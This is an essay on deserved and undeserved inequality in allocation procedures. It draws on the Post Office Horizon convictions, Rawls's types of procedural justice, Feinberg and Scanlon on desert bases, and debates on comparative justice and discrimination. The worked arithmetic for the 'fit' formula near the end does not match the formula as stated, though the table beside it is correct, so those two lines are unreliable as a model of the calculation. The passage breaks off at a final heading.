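# Deserved and Undeserved Inequality in Allocation Procedures

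## Procedures, outcomes and claims of desert

Courts, schools, lenders and welfare offices routinely treat people unequally. A court convicts one defendant and acquits another, and a teacher gives one paper an A and another a B. Such an inequality is deserved when the people differ in a feature that justifies it, such as guilt or the quality of their work, and undeserved when they are alike in that feature but are still treated differently. Philosophers have argued about desert, or what people deserve, since Plato and Aristotle. More recently, writers on statistical and automated decisions have borrowed the idea because they need a way to judge methods that will make mistakes about some people no matter how carefully they are designed.

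### The verdict and the trial

From about 1999 the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon, which sometimes showed losses that had never happened. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office relied on those figures to prosecute the people who ran its branches. One of them, Harjinder Butoy, pleaded not guilty to stealing about £206,000. In September 2008 the Crown Court convicted him on ten of eleven counts and sentenced him to 39 months in prison. He served about 14 months, went bankrupt and has not found work since. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that about 1,000 prosecutions based on Horizon evidence ended in conviction and that between 50 and 60, perhaps more, did not.

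Suzanne Palmer pleaded not guilty, and the court acquitted her after a three-day trial. She described her prosecution in *Exhibit WITN0224_02* (Palmer and Scully, 2021), an exchange of letters with Paul Scully, the minister who answered her about compensation. She wrote of the convicted postmasters, "I went through exactly the same process."

If both defendants were innocent, they were alike in the one respect that should have settled their verdicts, yet the verdicts differed. The fault in Butoy's case could lie in the verdict or in the trial.

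The judges who quashed Butoy's conviction, along with 38 others, considered whether the trial had been fair. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon, had not properly investigated them, and had not told the defence. It had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing while withholding the material they needed to do so. That was enough to make the convictions unsafe, so the judges did not have to establish that Butoy had taken nothing. They upheld three other convictions because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's being reliable.

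A bad trial is only part of the trouble, because a wrong verdict is a separate fault. If the Post Office withheld the same material from Palmer's lawyers, her trial had the same defect but still ended in the right verdict, although she lost her business and her home of 22 years anyway. A trial without the defect could also have ended in the wrong verdict. Suppose the prosecutors hand over everything, counsel are competent and the jury pays attention, but an unlucky run of coincidences points to an innocent man. He goes to prison, while a second innocent defendant, with better luck, goes home. Nobody in the courtroom has misbehaved, so the only remaining complaint is that he did not deserve the verdict. To make that complaint, one must be able to say what the right verdict was without referring to the trial.

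### What an allocation procedure is

An allocation procedure is a rule by which an institution gives people benefits, burdens or harms. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) describe this as a sequence of actions in which a person who meets some criterion X receives a certain outcome, U. For a criminal trial, they write U = 1 for acquittal and U = 0 for conviction.

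X is everything that in fact settles the verdict. It includes evidence and argument, but also unintended influences. Cangiotti and Loi's examples include the temperature of the room, a hungry judge and the colour of the defendant's skin. They also imagine a court that counts the characters in the two lawyers' written submissions and convicts if the total is prime. This court is absurd but follows a definite procedure, so describing how an institution reaches its outcomes does not show whether they are right. A defendant's innocence is a separate fact from X, and an innocent person can have the bad luck to look guilty.

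The outcome is what the person ends up with, which may differ from what an official or a machine believed about them. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* separates decisions that rely on machine learning into two stages: a prediction of some property, and a decision about who gets what, based at least partly on that prediction. If a lender predicts that an applicant will default and refuses the loan, the prediction belongs to the first stage and the refusal is the outcome.

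### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

Only some kinds of procedure have a right outcome that people can describe in advance. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds of procedure, and his examples have become standard.

Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with several people dividing a cake, where the just division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will leave the smallest slice, the cutter does best by making all the slices the same size. The procedure is perfect because the standard for a just result is independent of it, and it is sure to meet that standard, provided that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls thought such cases rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

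A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. The standard is again independent of the procedure, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no workable set of rules will always produce that result. Even if lawmakers choose rules of evidence that produce it most of the time, some innocent people will still go to prison. Rawls's "miscarriage of justice" is an error of this sort that comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than from human fault, as when a well-run trial convicts an innocent defendant. The Horizon convictions do not fit that description, because the Court of Appeal found a great deal of human fault.

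Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. People freely enter a series of fair bets, on which nobody can expect to gain or lose on average, and nobody cheats. Whatever distribution results is just, or at least not unjust, solely because it came about in this way. The bets must actually take place; the fact that fair bets could have produced a distribution does not justify imposing it. According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the outcome gets its justice from the procedure in the pure case, while in perfect and imperfect procedural justice the justice of the procedure depends on the outcomes it produces.

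Merit can serve as a standard for outcomes only when, as in the cake and trial cases, there is a right outcome independent of the procedure. The loser of a lottery may complain that the organisers rigged the draw, but not that it missed the person who ought to have won, because there was no such person before the draw. In a trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, even if nobody ever finds out which. Cangiotti and Loi therefore set pure procedures aside and assume that a person can objectively deserve something even if no feasible procedure would reveal it. This is a substantial assumption. Someone who holds that guilt is simply whatever a properly conducted trial finds is treating the trial as a pure procedure, and so cannot say that such a trial convicted an innocent man, though few people would accept this view of guilt.

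Outside the courtroom, the classification is more open to dispute because it can depend on one's theory of justice. Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income as a matter of pure procedure, so that whatever shares result from just background institutions are just, within a certain range. A utilitarian has a standard independent of any institution, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and so regards the same institutions as imperfect means of meeting it. Similarly, a lottery for school places is a pure procedure if every applicant has an equal claim, but an imperfect and poor procedure if some children need a place more than others.

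### The three parts of a desert claim

The claim that an innocent defendant deserves acquittal relies on a relation with three terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the pattern as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is the treatment, and B is the desert base, the fact about S that makes the treatment fitting. For example, a student deserves a high grade in virtue of excellent work, and a thief deserves punishment in virtue of the theft. Philosophers have long disputed which facts can serve as a desert base, and the candidates include effort, results and need.

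The deserved treatment, M, can be a benefit, a harm or neither. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* points out, a mediocre paper may deserve a C, which is neither. Some desert claims also include a strength, a time or a distributor. Two people may deserve the same thing, but one may deserve it more strongly. A taxpayer from whom the government has withheld too much may deserve, throughout March, to receive a refund on the first of April. The distributor is the person or body that should provide the treatment. Not every desert claim has one, since people often say that a hard worker deserves some good luck without supposing that anyone can supply it. An allocation procedure always has a distributor, so there is someone to whom people can complain.

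The base of a desert claim allows us to compare two people. If innocence makes acquittal fitting, then Butoy and Palmer had the same base, their innocence, and both deserved acquittal, but only one of them was acquitted.

### Desert and entitlement

A person can have a claim to something without deserving it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage, people are entitled to a treatment when they have the feature for which an institution's rules grant it. Desert does not depend on rules in this way.

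A wealthy man might leave his whole fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild who has never shown him any respect, and nothing to a poor grandchild who is kind and attentive. The vicious grandchild is clearly entitled to the fortune under the law of wills, but it is hard to believe that he deserves it. The other may well deserve some of the money but is entitled to none. An athlete might train for years, at some sacrifice, and reach championship level, only for the organisers to cancel the competition at the last minute. No rule of her sport promises a chance to compete to those who have trained hard, so she is not entitled to one, but many people would say that she deserves it.

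The dispute between Palmer and Scully involved the same distinction. Palmer wrote that the postmasters with overturned convictions deserved their compensation, and asked where hers was. Scully's reply concerned entitlement. Palmer belonged to a group of about 555 claimants who had sued the Post Office and accepted a full and final settlement of £57.75 million in 2019. In January 2022 Scully told her that compensation was open to people whom the Post Office had prosecuted without securing a conviction. Less than three weeks later he wrote again to explain that this did not include members of her group. Acquitted members therefore could not claim, although members whose convictions had been overturned could.

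Scully never denied that Palmer deserved compensation. He could have argued that she deserved less because she had not been convicted and sentenced. This argument about desert would have supported a smaller payment, but not the exclusion of acquitted people who had joined the group litigation while other acquitted people remained eligible. That distinction was based on the settlement, not on what anyone had suffered. By 2025 members of the group litigation had a separate redress scheme, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry examined at length. The rules and people's entitlements had changed, although the facts on which Palmer based her claim were the same.

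Some philosophers doubt that desert can be so independent of institutions. They point out that nobody could deserve first place in a motor race in a world without motor races. Defenders of the distinction grant that the particular prize depends on the institution, but argue that people deserve it for their effort and performance, which do not. They add that if desert were only a matter of existing rules, nobody could use it to criticise the rules. This second reply matters more for judging procedures. For example, a prisoner's sentence can follow correctly from a guilty verdict and still be undeserved because the prisoner is innocent.

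### Conditional probability and expected value

An imperfect procedure gets some cases wrong, so assessing it as a whole requires probabilities. Two ideas from probability theory are enough for most purposes. The figures below come from Cangiotti and Loi's invented population, in which a court convicts three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
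| Guilty | 1,875 | 625 | 2,500 |
| Innocent | 750 | 6,750 | 7,500 |
| Total | 2,625 | 7,375 | 10,000 |

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Mathematicians write it P(A | B) and read the bar as "given". In a table of counts, it is the share of B cases that are also A cases. The probability of conviction given innocence is 750 out of 7,500, or 10 per cent. Reversing the order changes the result, since the probability of innocence given conviction is 750 out of 2,625, or about 29 per cent. The same 750 people appear in both calculations, first as a share of the innocent and then as a share of the convicted.

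The expected value of an outcome is its average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If acquittal counts as 1 and conviction as 0, an innocent defendant here has an expected outcome of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and a guilty one has 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. With only these two values, the expected outcome is the chance of acquittal. The concept is more useful when outcomes come in amounts. If every conviction carries 30 months in prison, an innocent defendant's expected sentence is 0.1 × 30 = 3 months. Yet nobody in the table serves 3 months. Of the innocent defendants, 750 serve 30 months and 6,750 serve none. An expected value describes a person's prospects before the procedure runs, and people with identical prospects can end up with very different outcomes.

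On the Inquiry's figures, a person prosecuted on Horizon evidence had roughly a 92 to 95 per cent chance of being convicted. The chance that an innocent defendant would be convicted is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many defendants were innocent, and the courts recorded only verdicts.

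## What can make a person deserving

Innocence is the desert base for acquittal, but not for a prize or a salary. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg explored how desert bases vary with what is deserved in "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963), which shaped much of the later debate. Philosophers have since tried to work out what all desert bases have in common, which ones matter for pay and other economic goods, and whether any can justify giving some people more than others.

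### Feinberg's catalogue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Feinberg's examples of what people may deserve. A student may deserve a high grade for a good paper, and an athlete a prize for excelling in a competition. A researcher who perfects a serum against a disease may deserve gratitude, and a criminal may deserve the community's contempt. The victim of an industrial accident may deserve compensation from a negligent employer, and a diligent official may deserve promotion. Few people would dispute these claims, yet the reasons these people are deserving have no obvious feature in common, since the athlete excelled and the official worked hard, but the accident victim only suffered an injury.

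Feinberg concluded that nobody can state the conditions for desert in the abstract. He wrote that "the bases of desert vary with the mode of deserved treatment", a passage Grant Babcock quotes in an essay for Libertarianism.org. Feinberg called desert polar when a person can deserve either good or ill, as with reward and punishment, praise and blame, or compensation and liability. He called prizes and grades non-polar because people either deserve them or do not, so a runner who does not deserve the medal does not therefore deserve a fine.

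He also suggested that the basic thing people deserve is an attitude, such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve a grade or a penalty only because it is a fitting expression of that attitude.

A desert base is more than a minimum qualification. In Feinberg's example, a candidate for the American presidency must be a natural-born citizen and at least 35 to be eligible. To deserve the office, the candidate must also be intelligent, honest and fair-minded, and have a programme that is good for the country. Feinberg held that desert is always a reason for giving a person something, but not always a conclusive one. A less deserving candidate who wins a majority of the electoral votes should therefore still take office.

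*Desert Is a Dyadic Relation* (Napoletano 2022) argues that desert relates only a person and a treatment, and that the base explains why the relation holds rather than being a third term in it. Suppose a worker deserves an income because of the sacrifice the job demands. If the sacrifice were part of the fact that the worker deserves the income, a further base would have to explain that fact, and another base would have to explain the next one, without end. Napoletano adds that almost no other question about desert depends on this correction, so one still has to ask which facts can make a person deserving.

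### Three proposed limits

The mildest proposal is the aboutness principle, which says that a person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person. A student cannot deserve an A merely because somebody else in the class wrote a brilliant essay. The principle is hard to deny, but it excludes very little. In 1947 the philosopher E. F. Carritt imagined an outbreak of very cruel crimes in which no criminal can be caught, but the authorities could deter further crimes by framing and hanging an innocent man. The man plainly does not deserve to hang. Yet it is a fact about him that his hanging would have good consequences, so the aboutness principle cannot explain why this fact is not a desert base.

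The responsibility principle handles Carritt's case better. It requires that people be responsible for whatever makes them deserving, and the innocent man is not responsible for the usefulness of his death. McLeod (1995) gives other cases that support the principle in *On Being Deserving*, although he goes on to reject it. For example, a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint does not deserve blame for the shop's loss, and a student does not deserve a good grade for a paper that a roommate wrote.

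The counterexamples involve people who have suffered something. The philosopher Fred Feldman described a restaurant that makes its customers ill by serving spoiled food. The customers deserve compensation because the restaurant harmed them, but they are not responsible for the harm. Similarly, a child who falls painfully ill deserves care and sympathy from his parents without being responsible for the illness. McLeod infers that even if nobody had free will, victims of crime and disease might still deserve compensation or medical care. Acquittal is also an awkward case, since a person can be innocent of a theft without having done anything in particular to stay innocent.

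Smilansky (1996), in *The connection between responsibility and desert*, replied that responsibility is a condition for desert even in cases like Feldman's, because it can be a condition in two ways. Responsibility does seem to matter to the diners' claim, since a customer who knew the fish was bad and ate it in the hope of damages would deserve less, or nothing. But here responsibility for the harm weakens a claim that the harm created, whereas the original principle made responsibility necessary for any claim at all.

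Another reply is that the sick child needs care but does not, strictly speaking, deserve it. This makes the principle easier to defend by restricting it to desert for what people do. According to Miller in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, such desert requires control over the result, meaning that the person must intend it and bring it about through his or her own powers, not by a freak accident. Someone can meet this condition without being responsible for every talent involved, though Rawls thought that undeserved talents raised a deeper problem. The diners and the child are not counterexamples to this narrower principle. But the principle still fails as a rule for everything in Feinberg's catalogue, because the accident victim is in the same position as the diners.

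According to the temporality principle, a person must already have the desert base when he or she begins to deserve the treatment. This seems to explain why it would be wrong to punish people for crimes they have not yet committed. However, on Thursday, a man who will rob a bank the next day already has the property of being someone who will rob a bank. To exclude that property, a defender of the principle must add that facts about the future do not count, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Christopher New has argued that a person can deserve punishment before committing the offence.

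Feldman gives counterexamples to the view that people cannot deserve something because of what lies in the future. An army honours a soldier before he sets out on a dangerous mission he has volunteered for, and a charity sends terminally ill children to Disneyland. In Feldman's view, the soldier deserves the honour for what he is about to do, and the children deserve their trip for what they are going to suffer. Not everyone accepts this. One could reply that the soldier has already volunteered and the children are already ill, so what makes them deserving lies in the present. This reply works quite well for the children but less well for the soldier, because if he slipped away the night before the mission, many people would say that he had not deserved the honour.

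According to Babcock, David Schmidtz argues in *How to Deserve* (2002) that people can come to deserve an opportunity after they receive it, through what they do with it. On this view, it is often too soon to tell whether someone deserved a lucky start in life. This may be a sensible way to judge a life in retrospect, but it gives little help to an admissions officer, who must choose among applicants today and can only predict what they will do.

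### Four candidates for one pay rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who works hard, is productive and loyal, and needs more money because of health problems in his family. People may agree that he deserves a rise while disagreeing about the reason. The disagreement matters once these features belong to different people. Suppose that a firm can afford one rise and has four candidates:

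- Ada works the longest hours, with ordinary results.
- Ben goes home early but brings in the most revenue.
- Chloe is the best engineer in the firm, but the firm cancelled the product she designed.
- Dan does average work and has a seriously ill daughter.

If effort is the base, Ada should get the rise. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski argued in 1985 that effort is the only legitimate desert base, because success depends partly on things beyond a person's control. McLeod objects that the victim of a brutal assault deserves sympathy and compensation without having made any effort to be a victim. A wonderful violinist may also deserve admiration for her playing even if it is no burden to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that quixotic effort rarely counts as a desert base, so Ada's claim would be weak if she spent her evenings polishing reports that nobody would read.

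Ben has the best claim if contribution is the base. Miller argues that people who voluntarily use their abilities to benefit others should expect rewards in proportion to the value of what they contribute. John Stuart Mill thought that justice alone could not settle the choice between effort and contribution, and that only social utility could. Miller replies that effort and contribution overlap more than Mill allowed. The effort that counts is intelligently directed, so that one can expect it to produce something valuable. Talent contributes nothing until someone develops and uses it, which normally takes effort. It is still disputed whether to discount the part of Ben's contribution that comes entirely from greater natural talent.

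In *Why Not Be a Desertist?* (2019), Huub Brouwer and Thomas Mulligan give a stronger defence of contribution. They criticise luck egalitarianism, which holds, roughly, that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck that people did not choose to risk. They argue that this theory fails to compensate people justly for socially valuable contributions that arise from luck, whether or not those people chose to gamble. Miller would agree that a lucky talent does not cancel desert, but he denies that people can become deserving by accidentally producing a good result.

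Contribution is also hard to measure. Miller recounts several objections that the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised against using prices, an obvious measure. Buyers can misjudge what a service is worth, and sellers can form a monopoly. Prices also fall when more people offer the same service, but it is odd to think that Ben deserves less because other people have learned to do his job. When several people make something together, it may be impossible to say how much each of them contributed.

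Chloe's claim depends on excellence. She performed better than anyone else, but the firm gained nothing from it. This would hardly matter in an examination or a music competition, where judges assess the performance. Her claim to higher pay is less secure, since a firm usually pays people to do something useful for it. Someone might also object that she owes her ability to luck. *How to Deserve* answers that everyone has whatever they have partly through luck, and that luck does not make people deserving but is morally neutral without further argument. On this view, which would also help Ben, the luck behind Chloe's skill neither gives her a claim nor takes one away.

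The manager might instead give the rise to whichever employee would otherwise resign. That would be an incentive, which concerns future behaviour, whereas a reward for Ben's sales or Ada's hours concerns what they have already done. Miller points out that incentives and rewards can conflict. People who love their jobs need less incentive to do them, but we do not usually think they should earn less for that reason.

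Different bases can be used for different purposes, or combined. Miller suggests that a school can give one prize to the pupil with the best results and another to the pupil who tried hardest, or weigh both in an overall judgement. Similarly, McLeod holds that several bases can each give a person a prima facie claim, which counts in the person's favour but may be outweighed by other claims. What someone deserves all in all depends on the weights of these claims. The manager, who has only one rise to give, would still need to know those weights.

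### Need as a base or a rival

Philosophers disagree about whether Dan's claim is one of desert. McLeod includes need in his list of desert bases, along with innocent suffering, moral worth and effort, but Miller treats it as a separate principle of justice, alongside desert, equality and entitlement. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues also separate need from desert in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021). In their example, an employment agency has a limited number of support programmes for jobseekers. The agency could apply desert by favouring those who have contributed most to public welfare, or need by favouring those whose resources fall below a set threshold.

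The case for separating need and desert is that a desert base should be something we can evaluate as good or bad, a condition Kuppler and colleagues adopt. Dan's hardship is bad for him, but it reflects neither well nor badly on him. If desert is a matter of deserving attitudes such as admiration or contempt, then need does not seem to be a desert base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difficulty with a sick, abandoned child, whom it would make no sense to admire or condemn. It adds that the difficulty disappears if pity and compassion are among the relevant attitudes.

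The manager could give Dan the rise under either description. The classification matters more to someone who thinks that justice consists entirely in giving people what they deserve. If need is a desert base, they can easily explain why justice requires medical care for the sick. If it is not, they must deny that justice requires this care or find another desert base for it.

### Desertist theories of justice

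Desertist theories identify justice with people getting what they deserve. They differ over which goods people deserve, what makes people deserve them (the desert bases) and who should distribute them. Leibniz thought that people should have happiness in proportion to their virtue and their will to serve the common good, and left it to God to arrange this in the afterlife. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls attacked a version that would require governments to match happiness to virtue on earth. Miller thinks this attack misses what most people believe, because they are not usually talking about moral virtue when they say that someone deserves a job or a salary.

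Feldman defends a more modest theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Bradford Skow. It covers only political and economic goods, such as rights, police protection, tax refunds and access to public services. The distributor is normally the government, and the desert bases are facts that a government ought to take into account, such as being a citizen, being vulnerable to robbers or having suffered unjustified harm from a public agency. A country is perfectly just in this sense if its government ensures that citizens receive all the political and economic goods they deserve, even though some may still lose races they deserved to win or never receive an apology they deserve from a spouse.

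Feinberg was not a desertist, and he doubted that desert could support unequal incomes except as compensation. His example was refuse collection, a disagreeable but necessary job. Collectors who do it through bad luck or lack of opportunity deserve extra money to make up for the unpleasantness. But if people deserve income only as compensation, distributing it solely by desert would bring everyone to the same overall level of benefit. Feinberg did not recommend this. He thought larger incomes might encourage people to develop useful skills and create more wealth for everyone, but he did not think this made the larger incomes deserved.

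### Scanlon's objection

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued more generally that desert has no fundamental role in distributive justice, in work published in 2013 and 2018. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument has roughly these steps:

1. An institution's rules may entitle a person to a benefit without showing that the person deserves it, because the institution may be unjust.
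2. The good consequences of giving someone a benefit do not show that the person deserves it either.
3. A person deserves a form of treatment only if it is a standard way of expressing an attitude that the person deserves.
4. The desert base must involve the person's own behaviour or character.
5. The main candidates for justifying larger economic shares are moral merit, productive effort, other socially valuable contributions and special talent. Each of them either is not a desert base or cannot explain why some people deserve larger shares than others.
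6. A just institution can give people claims to unequal shares, but something other than desert must justify the institution.

Scanlon concludes that claims to deserve economic benefits are either invalid or really some other kind of justice claim. In the case of the pay rise, Ben may well deserve his colleagues' gratitude, but they could express it with a toast or a letter of thanks. Showing that he deserves a larger salary takes a further argument. If the firm has a fair bonus scheme, Ben has a claim under it, and Scanlon would then ask what makes the scheme fair.

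The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a desertist reply to the last step. Perhaps citizens deserve to live in a country with a just system of distribution, because they need one to flourish and cannot create it individually. Desert would then justify the institution as well as the shares it produces. The entry leaves open whether this reply succeeds.

This reply makes need a desert base, so it conflicts with Scanlon's requirement that the base involve a person's behaviour or character. A desertist can cite the poisoned diners and the sick child as reasons to reject that requirement. But even if all citizens deserve a system that lets them flourish, it does not follow that the system should pay Ben more than Ada. The desertist would also have to show that people need unequal pay to flourish, and that argument might turn out to be about incentives.

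Miller's account suggests a different reply, though he does not set out to answer Scanlon. He thinks the main role of desert may be to help us choose institutions, by identifying those most likely to reward people as they deserve. Such institutions would remove discrimination that keeps some people out of jobs they deserve, and monopolies that give their owners undeserved profits. If he is right, desert helps justify the institutions, contrary to Scanlon's last step. The reply still assumes that contribution, or something like it, is a desert base for income, which Scanlon disputes. Miller supports this assumption largely by appealing to ordinary convictions about justice. He argues, for example, that desert explains what people find objectionable about racial and gender pay gaps.

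*Distributive Justice and Economic Desert* (Scheffler, 2003) argues that a theory of justice can reject distribution according to desert and still treat effort and contribution as significant. A firm could therefore have good reasons to reward Ada's hours or Ben's sales even if neither strictly deserves the money.

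## Why unequal outcomes for equally deserving people are unjust

If two people are equal in whatever makes someone deserve a punishment or a salary, they deserve the same treatment, and an institution that treats them differently seems to wrong one of them. Butoy's case is easy to explain, because he was innocent and deserved an acquittal he did not get. He would have a complaint even if the Post Office had never prosecuted anyone else. It is harder to explain what complaint a person has when he gets exactly what he deserves but someone equally deserving does better.

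### Adam and Eve

Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, imagine that Adam and Eve have equally horrible records and both deserve to burn in Hell for ever. God sends Adam there for ever but lets Eve leave after a year. When Adam protests, God answers that he got what he deserved and has no reason to complain.

A perfectly just God would not have let Eve off, so Avraham and Statman move the story to an earthly court. Suppose that Adam and Eve commit the same crime and that each deserves ten years in prison. The judge sentences Adam to ten years and Eve to five, and nobody can now lengthen Eve's sentence. Adam could argue as follows:

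1. Adam and Eve are alike in every respect that bears on punishment, so they deserve the same sentence.
2. Justice requires courts to give equally deserving offenders equal sentences.
3. The court gave Adam twice as long a sentence as Eve.
4. The pair of sentences is therefore unjust.
5. A court that sentences equally deserving people unequally wrongs the one with the harsher sentence.
6. The court therefore wronged Adam and, since it cannot lengthen Eve's sentence, it should reduce his to five years.

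God in effect rejects premise 2. On the noncomparative view, justice requires a court to give each offender the sentence they deserve. Equal sentences for equal crimes are a by-product of getting each case right, not a separate requirement. Here the court got Adam's case right and Eve's wrong. Adam may object to Eve's sentence, but so may any other citizen, and reducing his own would only add a second mistake. Ernest van den Haag, a leading supporter of the death penalty, similarly argued that if murderers deserve to die, each execution of a guilty murderer is just, even if the courts discriminate in choosing whom to spare.

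Premise 5 is also open to doubt. Someone might agree that the two sentences are unjust as a pair but think that the court wronged Eve's victim, not Adam.

### Feinberg's distinction

Joel Feinberg set out the distinction behind this dispute in "Noncomparative Justice" (1974). An injustice is comparative if it depends on how other people fare, or would have fared, and noncomparative if it does not. Punishing an innocent person is a clear noncomparative injustice because, as Feinberg pointed out, it would be unjust to that person even if the guilty party suffered the same punishment or worse.

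An outcome can meet one standard and fail the other. The table shows possible sentences for Adam and Eve, in years, if each deserves ten.

| Adam | Eve | Who gets the deserved sentence? | Are the sentences equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Both | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | Only Adam | No |
| 5 | 5 | Neither | Yes |
| 15 | 10 | Only Eve | No |
| 15 | 15 | Neither | Yes |

If two people deserve the same sentence but get different ones, at least one of them gets the wrong sentence. Most people who accept God's reply can therefore agree that it was unjust for Eve to get too little punishment. They deny only that the inequality was a further injustice and that Adam was its victim. Some retributivists would not agree even that Eve's light sentence was unjust, because they think justice permits deserved punishment but does not require it.

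The argument assumes there is one exact sentence both people deserve. Hurka (2003), in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, doubts that any crime deserves an exact number of years, months and days. He suggests that a crime deserves at best a sentence within a vague band, such as one to two years. Two conscientious judges could then give one year and two years for the same crime, and neither sentence would be undeserved. Only a comparative principle could explain what is wrong with the difference, and Hurka thinks this gives some support to uniform sentencing rules.

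The two standards can also conflict. In *Fairness as comparative desert*, Wu (2022) supposes that pickpockets deserve three months in jail. If Alex gets three months and Beth gets three years, Beth can complain under both standards. If Alex gets one month and Beth gets two, Beth can complain that Alex did better, but her own sentence is already more lenient than she deserves. Wu concludes that, other things being equal, both should serve three months, so Beth's complaint does not justify shortening her sentence.

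### Hellman on discrimination

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman applied Feinberg's distinction to discrimination in "Two Concepts of Discrimination" (2016). Suppose a university takes race into account and rejects a white applicant while admitting a black applicant with the same qualifications. On a comparative conception, whether this is discrimination depends on whether the university treated the two applicants as equals. On a noncomparative conception, the white applicant has a right to a decision that ignores race, and we can tell whether the university violated that right from that decision alone. Hellman finds the noncomparative conception in many arguments against affirmative action, but thinks the term "discrimination" loses its moral resonance when it is understood this way.

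She also argues that the two kinds of injustice call for different remedies. A judge who may choose any sentence between five and ten years might give one accomplice five years and an equally guilty one ten. The judge could correct this comparative injustice by raising one sentence or lowering the other. But if the law entitles a prisoner to a five-year sentence and the judge imposes seven, the judge can correct the injustice only by reducing the sentence to five years.

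Simons (2016), in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, replies that discrimination is always comparative. The rejected applicant complains that race put them at a disadvantage, and would have no complaint without that disadvantage. To test this, Simons imagines a tax authority that makes black people file their returns on 1 April and white people on 15 April, then swaps the dates every year. Neither group loses out in the long run, but the policy is still troubling. He concedes that this may show a noncomparative right, but suspects that people object mainly because using racial categories this way could deepen existing racial divisions, which is a concern about inequality.

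Hellman and Simons also disagree about arbitrary rules. Hellman imagines a university that, out of stupidity, prefers applicants who wear glasses. In her view, applicants without glasses can complain that the university burdened them for no good reason. They can't complain that it failed to treat them as equals, because they merely had bad luck. Simons answers that the university could easily have foreseen and avoided the effect. He adds the case of a judge who gives one of two similar offenders a longer sentence because she dislikes his hairdo. It would be strange to tell this offender that he was just unlucky.

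### Disrespect and bad luck

Avraham and Statman agree that a court can wrong Adam by giving him the sentence he deserves, but they do not think equality matters in itself. They see unequal sentences as a sign that the judge may have misjudged what Adam or Eve deserved, or acted out of disrespect for Adam.

Suppose Adam gets ten years in prison because the judge is prejudiced against his ethnic group. Making people suffer is normally wrong, but deserved punishment is an exception. Avraham and Statman argue that this exception does not apply when the motive is racist. They cite the philosopher Steven Sverdlik, who held that refusing to sell someone a house can be permissible in itself but wrong when the motive is racism.

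Now suppose the prison has room for only one of them. The judge tosses a coin, and Adam goes to prison. Avraham and Statman think he has no complaint, because he suffered bad luck rather than injustice. In an example from Stephen Nathanson, a state executes people who committed murder on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday and imprisons the rest. Nathanson thought this unjust because the day of the week has nothing to do with the crime. Avraham and Statman reply that if all the murderers deserve to die, those who are executed have merely been unlucky.

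Hurka suggests another reason why discrimination seems worse than mere arbitrariness. We may care about people's chances of punishment as well as the punishments they receive. When the police leave some murders unsolved but spread their efforts evenly, every murderer has the same chance of escaping, whereas racial discrimination gives black murderers worse prospects than white murderers. If this explanation is right, comparison still matters in the coin case, but we should compare Adam's and Eve's chances before the toss.

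The disrespect account does not easily cover a judge who is lenient to Eve because he thinks women should spend less time in prison. The judge has no contempt for Adam, and Avraham and Statman leave open whether Adam can complain. Yet Adam will serve five more years than Eve because he is a man, and an account of unequal punishment should explain what is wrong with that.

Avraham and Statman also consider how much to reduce Adam's sentence if disrespect did play a part. A strict rule would give him no more than Eve. But the same rule would entitle every equally culpable offender to the lowest sentence anyone had ever received under that legal system. Avraham and Statman therefore prefer to reduce Adam's sentence substantially, though not necessarily to five years.

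### Desert as a multiplier and as fit

Philosophers have also tried to state precisely how desert affects the value of an outcome. They usually measure how well a person's life goes in units of welfare, assume that each person deserves a certain number of units, and add up what each life contributes to the outcome's value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates two formulas with a pair of people called Smith and Jones. Smith deserves 10 units and Jones deserves 20. One formula treats desert as a multiplier:

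contribution = welfare received × welfare deserved

Suppose we have 10 units to give to either Smith or Jones, and both would otherwise have nothing. Giving them to Smith produces a value of 100, and giving them to Jones produces 200. It seems right to favour Jones, who deserves more. But under the multiplier, giving the units to Jones still produces more value even if he already has 100 units, five times what he deserves, and Smith has none.

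The other formula subtracts a penalty for the distance between what people get and what they deserve:

contribution = welfare received − |welfare deserved − welfare received|

The vertical bars make the distance positive in either direction. Jones, who receives 100 units, contributes |100 − 80| = 20, and Smith, who receives none, contributes |0 − 10| = 10.

| Option | Smith has | Jones has | Multiplier total | Fit total |
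|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Give Smith 10 more | 10 | 100 | 2,100 | 30 |
| Give Jones 10 more | 0 | 110 | 2,200 | 10 |

The fit formula rightly favours Smith. Giving Jones another 10 units would add nothing, because it would take him 10 units further from what he deserves.

### Equal shares among equals

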